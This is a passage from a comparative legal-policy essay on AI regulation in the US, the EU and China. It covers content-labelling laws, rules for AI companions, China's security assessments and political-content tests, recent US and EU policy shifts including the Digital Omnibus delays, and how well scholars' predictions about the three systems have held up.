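California's AI Transparency Act applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and provide a tool for checking whether their system made a piece of content. JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026* presents the law as a counterpart to Article 50 and part of a returning Brussels Effect. The California law was due to start on 1 January 2026, but a later law, AB 853, moved the date to 2 August, the day the European duty began. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

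The American law is the narrowest because it leaves out text and smaller companies. China's reaches furthest because it also binds platforms and ordinary users. From 2027, AB 853 will narrow that gap by requiring large platforms in California to look for hidden disclosures and show them to users.

California's hidden disclosure must identify the provider and carry a unique reference, much like the Chinese label, whereas Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires only that a machine can recognise the content as artificial. California and China differ in how they treat the person who made the content. California's checking tool must not reveal personal information about that person, while a Chinese service may omit the visible label at a user's request only if it keeps records for at least six months.

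The Chinese and European labelling rules have overlapping aims. Zhang Linghan, the Beijing law professor, said the Chinese measures are meant to limit false and harmful information and make content easier to trace, according to Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*. The preamble of the AI Act also mentions misinformation, along with fraud and the deception of consumers. A Chinese viewer who avoids a scam because of a label benefits just as a European would. But the Chinese system also gives officials a better chance of finding out who made a video they dislike. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that China regulates AI output more completely than anyone else, but that the duties serve state control of content and leave individuals with few remedies.

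### AI companions

The three jurisdictions divide differently over rules on AI companions, which are chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft in December 2025. It issued the final rules with four other agencies in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The draft required providers to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use and to have a human take over when a user threatened suicide. According to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, it also restricted emotional manipulation and required separate consent to use people's conversations. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) warned that the draft could significantly burden companies.

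California's companion law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026 and contains some similar requirements. Companies must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, then every three hours they must also remind the user to take a break and state that the companion is not human. New York has required comparable reminders for users of all ages since November 2025.

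The EU has no statute specifically about companions. The AI Act requires a chatbot's provider to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and it bans systems that manipulate people or exploit their age in ways likely to cause significant harm. To stop a companion from encouraging dependence, a European regulator would have to show such harm. In California, a company that omits a required reminder breaks the law even if no one is harmed.

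On this subject, Chinese rules and American state rules resemble each other more than either resembles the EU's, probably because lawmakers in both places were responding to similar stories about lonely or suicidal users. Bradford's three models would not lead one to expect this. However, the Chinese measures also aim to protect national security, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), and the draft banned political content much as the Interim Measures do. Californians who are harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, whereas the Chinese rules rely mainly on officials to enforce them.

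### Security assessments and political content

The broadest recent comparison of the three legal systems is by Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance in China*. They find that security assessments differ in form, such as whether they are mandatory, and in function. China assesses services before release and considers national security, while the EU and the United States put more weight on managing risks afterwards. All three have developed ways to detect and label AI content, but the Chinese rules do less to notify and protect users. Wang, Lin and colleagues call the three approaches to content moderation "strikingly different". China's filing system concentrates on services that influence public opinion, whereas they describe European and American reporting duties for high-risk systems as non-ideological.

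Their contrast between China's single regulator and the more scattered authorities elsewhere is too simple. Seven bodies issued the Interim Measures and five issued the companion rules, and Shi described similar fragmentation in privacy enforcement. The finding on security assessments is more convincing, because the Interim Measures make the assessment depend on a service's ability to influence opinion.

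Other comparisons show how much the results depend on the method. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) sorts rules from the three jurisdictions under five headings, including misuse, illegal content and algorithmic harms. It counts only measures that deal directly with generative AI and leaves out privacy law. This keeps the comparison manageable but makes the United States look less regulated than it is, because American agencies mostly apply older, general laws. Meng, in *Risk-Based and Proportionate Regulation of Generative AI*, ranks the EU, the United States, China and Britain by how effective their regulation is. He asks whether each measure suits its purpose, is necessary and has benefits that justify its burdens. This test can identify badly designed rules, but it cannot establish whether companies comply.

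Rules on political content are the hardest to reconcile with the view that similar duties reflect similar aims. Chinese, European and American authorities all want AI companies to test their models and prevent harmful output. In China, a 2024 technical standard for the security assessment, TC260-003, requires developers to write at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer and at least 500 that it should answer, the latter on subjects including China's political system and history. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. To comply, a chatbot therefore has to discuss politics in a way that officials accept rather than avoid the subject altogether. Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, argues that such controls spread abroad with Chinese models.

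Neither the AI Act nor California's laws impose a comparable political test. European law also bans some speech, such as incitement to terrorism, but its bans differ from China's in whom they benefit. The Chinese rules protect the ruling party from criticism, though the same article also prohibits discrimination and protects privacy. Huq observes that one statute can serve both the state and the individual. Counting matching clauses will therefore overstate how similar the laws' aims are.

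It is also hard to tell from the wording which clauses officials use. Wang and colleagues find that China rarely punishes digital platforms. Dorwart wrote in 2023 that, as far as he knew, nobody had enforced the privacy law's safeguards against harmful automated decisions. If regulators enforce the political clauses and neglect the protective ones, Chinese users get much less protection than the law provides on paper.

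## What the three governments have done since 2025

Officials can leave a clause in a law unused for years, so the scholars' predictions need checking against what governments do. Since January 2025, the US government has dropped most of its interest in AI safety rules, the EU has postponed part of the AI Act, and the Chinese government has kept adding narrow rules while promising a general law.

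### Washington and the states

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. On 23 July the White House published its AI Action Plan, which describes AI as a race with China that the United States must win. The plan aims to speed up innovation, build data centres and power infrastructure, and persuade other countries to adopt American AI. It also calls for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Mok's *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* contrasts this with China's plan for global AI governance, which was published three days later and endorses fighting bias and discrimination.

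The administration has also tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In mid-2025 the House of Representatives put a moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. But a president cannot repeal a state law by order. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework in which it asked Congress to override the states.

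Congress did act on one AI harm. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, gives platforms 48 hours after a complaint to remove intimate images, including deepfakes, published without the subject's consent.

California's main AI safety law, SB 53 of 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of these models must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The governor had vetoed a much stricter bill a year earlier to protect the state's AI industry. New York's RAISE Act originally resembled the vetoed bill, but the state rewrote it in 2026 to match California's law. Pierre Larouche, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, notes in CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) that California's definitions parallel those of the EU's AI Act, which also puts extra duties on the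 most powerful models.

Colorado has moved away from the European design. Its 2024 law was the clearest American example of a statute structured like the AI Act, but the state delayed it under pressure from industry and the federal government, then rewrote it on 14 May 2026. The new version drops the duties to manage risks and assess impacts, and lets people ask for a human to review an automated decision. The GDPR contains a similar right, so the new version may still reflect some European influence. Even so, the rewrite removed most of the best American evidence that legislatures copy the AI Act. In 2025 Texas, then under Republican control, unexpectedly forbade public authorities to use AI for social scoring, which the AI Act also bans.

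Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Hashim thinks this makes strong AI legislation much more likely, although he doubts that AI decided many votes outside local races and ballot measures (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026). Voters approved more than 30 measures restricting data centres. Bracy expects closer oversight from Congress and more activity in the states (*Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, 2026).

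New federal statutes will be harder to pass. Trump keeps his veto, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Even the largest majorities Hashim thought possible, 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats, fall short of the two-thirds needed to override it. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, written with Lisa Klaassen and Kate Klonick, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard and closer ties to Europe are possible. A federal standard could weaken regulation if Congress used it to replace tougher state laws.

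### Europe postpones its strictest rules

The European Commission proposed the AI part of the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. Parliament approved the final version on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). It came into force on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The main change is a delay for "high-risk" systems, on which the AI Act places its heaviest duties. The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives two reasons: technical standards were late, and member states had been slow to set up their supervisory systems. The law presumes that a company following an official standard complies with the matching duties, so without standards companies are less sure how to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October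 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month.

| Date | AI Act rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices; duty to train staff in AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules; enforcement begins |
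| 2 December 2026 | Bans added by the Omnibus; marking of AI output by older systems |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring (16 months late) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices (12 months late) |

The Omnibus also permanently reduces some duties, including one already in force. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they need only take measures to support such learning. A narrower definition of "safety component" removes some systems from the high-risk class, such as those that only improve performance or convenience. Some concessions for small firms now extend to somewhat larger ones.

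The EU made its law stricter in one area. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems designed to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material because the provider did not install reasonable safeguards.

Scholars disagree about how much the EU has changed direction. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates and calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real". Larouche, who wrote before the final vote, thought the EU was clearly giving more weight to innovation. The high-risk duties are still in the Act, which supports Raposo's reading for now. But a second delay would be easy to justify if the remaining standards are not ready by late 2027, and nobody can judge how the duties are enforced before then.

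American pressure may have contributed to the delay. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered unfair to American companies. In November, days after the Commission published its proposal, his commerce secretary linked lower tariffs on European steel to changes in EU digital rules. The Commission also had its own reasons, since Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness had called for loosening the Act in September 2024, before Trump's re-election. It is unclear from the order of events how much the tariffs mattered, and the new ban on sexual deepfakes suggests that European legislators were still willing to regulate foreign companies.

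### China promises a law

China amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2026. A new article in the law promises state support for AI research, training data and computing power, and calls for ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It sets general policy and gives AI developers no detailed duties. The amendments also raised the maximum fine for the most serious breaches of network security to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million).

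China's government says it is speeding up work on a general AI law. At a briefing on 31 July 2026, a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's planning agency, promised faster progress and a balance between development and security, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. Another official of the agency repeated the promise on 3 November, describing a "basic, comprehensive" law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Three days later, China's legislature adopted laws on subjects including cross-border corruption and Antarctica, but Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists no AI law among them.

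The timing is uncertain, because the cabinet's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 already listed a draft AI law and China still has not passed one. It is also unclear whether a general law would tighten regulation or mainly promote the industry. The officials quoted work for an agency responsible for economic growth, which suggests that promotion will be a large part of it. But the July spokesman also spoke of responding to AI's effects on jobs and income, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. Larouche had found little concern about job losses in his study of Chinese policy up to the spring.

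China's enforcement has increased, although mostly against minor products. In April 2025 the CAC began a campaign against the misuse of AI, and in June it reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and chatbots. The campaign led to no penalty comparable to the fine on Alibaba. Its targets included unregistered services and tools that "undress" people in photographs, a kind of tool the EU has now banned. With the Take It Down Act in the United States, all three governments have acted against the same harm within about a year and a half, which is unusual. China removed products through an administrative campaign, the United States required platforms to take down images, and the EU placed duties on the makers of AI systems.

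International AI summits continued in Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026, and on 6 November 2026 China ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization.

### Is American policy becoming more Chinese?

Larouche thinks US federal policy is moving closer to China's. He compares governments on two measures. The first is direct state control, meaning how far a government is both willing and able to steer AI. The second is private power, which ranges from dispersed to concentrated in a few firms. The AI Act taken alone ranks high on both, with a strong state regulating strong, independent companies. China ranks high on state control but low on private power because its companies, however large, are subordinate to the state.

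Larouche reads the Action Plan as moving the US government closer to China's approach. The plan treats the whole industry, from chips to models, as a national asset in the government's charge, and says surprisingly little about the companies that built it. He also cites the administration's interference with individual firms, including the Defense Department's public dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

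On the left side of Larouche's chart, a huge company counts as having little private power whether it obeys the state or colludes with it. The chart therefore cannot distinguish a government that commands AI companies from one that those companies have captured. Larouche considers capture less likely, because a captured government would have given the companies a more prominent place in the plan. This is weak evidence, since companies with influence over a plan might prefer not to appear in it.

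He also relies heavily on a policy document that the administration has not always followed. Larouche notes that, contrary to the plan, the administration has allowed sales of advanced chips to China in return for a share of the profits. His claim concerns methods of control more than the substance of the rules. Federal law contains nothing like China's bans on political content. The nearest equivalent is a July 2025 executive order that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it does not apply to companies that do not sell to the government.

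CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies. Amazon, Microsoft, the Indian company TCS and the Belgian regulator IBPT gave the project support or input, and Samsung gave input. CERRE attributes the views to Larouche alone. Some would suit the sponsors, such as his argument that private power in AI is less entrenched than policymakers assume, for which one of his examples is an Amazon service that offers customers a choice of models. The sponsors would not welcome other conclusions, such as his call to keep enforcing the Digital Markets Act, which binds both Amazon and Microsoft.

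### The Brussels Effect after the AI Act

Charles Mok, a researcher at Stanford and former Hong Kong legislator, argued in November 2025 that the Brussels Effect is weaker for AI than it was for privacy. Governments now compete through subsidies and export controls, and Europe struggles to agree on one industrial policy. Many countries also want AI models trained on their own languages and cultures. Politicians and companies in France and Germany complain that the AI Act burdens start-ups.

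Mok's argument mainly concerns the spread of EU rules through companies, since a country that wants a national AI model can still copy European law. A model built for its home market may never be sold in Europe, and its developer would then have no reason to follow EU rules. Mok recommends a "Brussels Agenda" in which Europe would work actively on international standards and defend a role for researchers, companies and civil society in setting them. His essay offers little direct evidence about which countries have copied or rejected the AI Act.

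In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Bradford blamed Europe's weakness in technology on a fragmented digital market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and a failure to attract foreign talent, rather than on regulation. If she is right, the Omnibus will do little for European AI companies, because it does not address those problems. In 2025 she argued that the American retreat from regulation gave Europe an opening to lead. The EU has only partly taken that opening, since it postponed its most ambitious rules the following year.

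### Bradford's predictions

Bradford expected lasting conflict between China and the democracies without a complete break in trade, and the record supports her on both counts. The Action Plan treats China as a rival throughout, yet American companies still sell China advanced chips. She also expected the democracies to draw together against China, but the Trump administration has threatened Europe over its digital rules.

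She also predicted that other democracies would move towards the European model. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives this some support. However, Larouche finds that Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore mostly rely on guidelines and existing laws, partly because strict rules could hurt their own small AI companies more than large foreign ones. This part of her prediction has been less accurate for AI than it was for privacy.

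Bradford's more tentative forecast, that the United States would align with Europe, has so far not come true at the federal level. California and New York have moved somewhat closer to Europe in their rules for the largest developers, while Colorado has moved away from it. The new Congress could still align federal law with Europe's, though the obstacles Bradford named all remain. She did not anticipate that the EU would narrow the gap by loosening its own rules.

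The chip sales also test her claim that each government falls back on its own principles in hard cases. A market-driven government with an exception for national security should either let the companies sell freely or forbid the sale, not charge them for permission. One decision does not refute a tendency, but together with the Action Plan's interest in the whole industry, it makes "market-driven" a poor description of current federal policy, even though the government still imposes few duties on AI developers.

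Europe's ban on sexual deepfakes fits the rights-driven model well, but delaying protections to help businesses conflicts with it. The French and German complaints lend some support to Huq's rival account, in which European rules soften once Europe has AI companies to protect. But the delay also helps American providers, and late standards would have caused problems regardless of who owned the companies.

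### Zhang's predictions

Zhang expected China to stay lenient towards AI companies until something went badly wrong, while controlling political content strictly throughout. The prediction about political content has held, since the 2026 rules for AI companions combine new protections with the familiar concern for national security. The prediction of leniency is only half right. The government has continued to promote AI, launching an "AI+" initiative in August 2025 to spread the technology through the whole economy. But it has also introduced labelling duties, the AI companion rules and a large enforcement campaign, though there has been no disaster on the scale Zhang had in mind.

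This steady tightening counts against Angela Huyue Zhang's model and better fits Sheehan's and Zhang Linghan's accounts of gradual rule-making. Angela Huyue Zhang could reply that the new rules place little burden on the leading companies and that the campaign mostly hit small products. Whether that is true depends on how often officials punish large developers, which the CAC's total of 3,500 products does not measure.

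None of the measures since 2025 followed a disaster, so her prediction of a sudden and excessive crackdown after one remains untested. A general AI law could make such a crackdown more or less likely, but only if the final text gives one agency real authority over the others.
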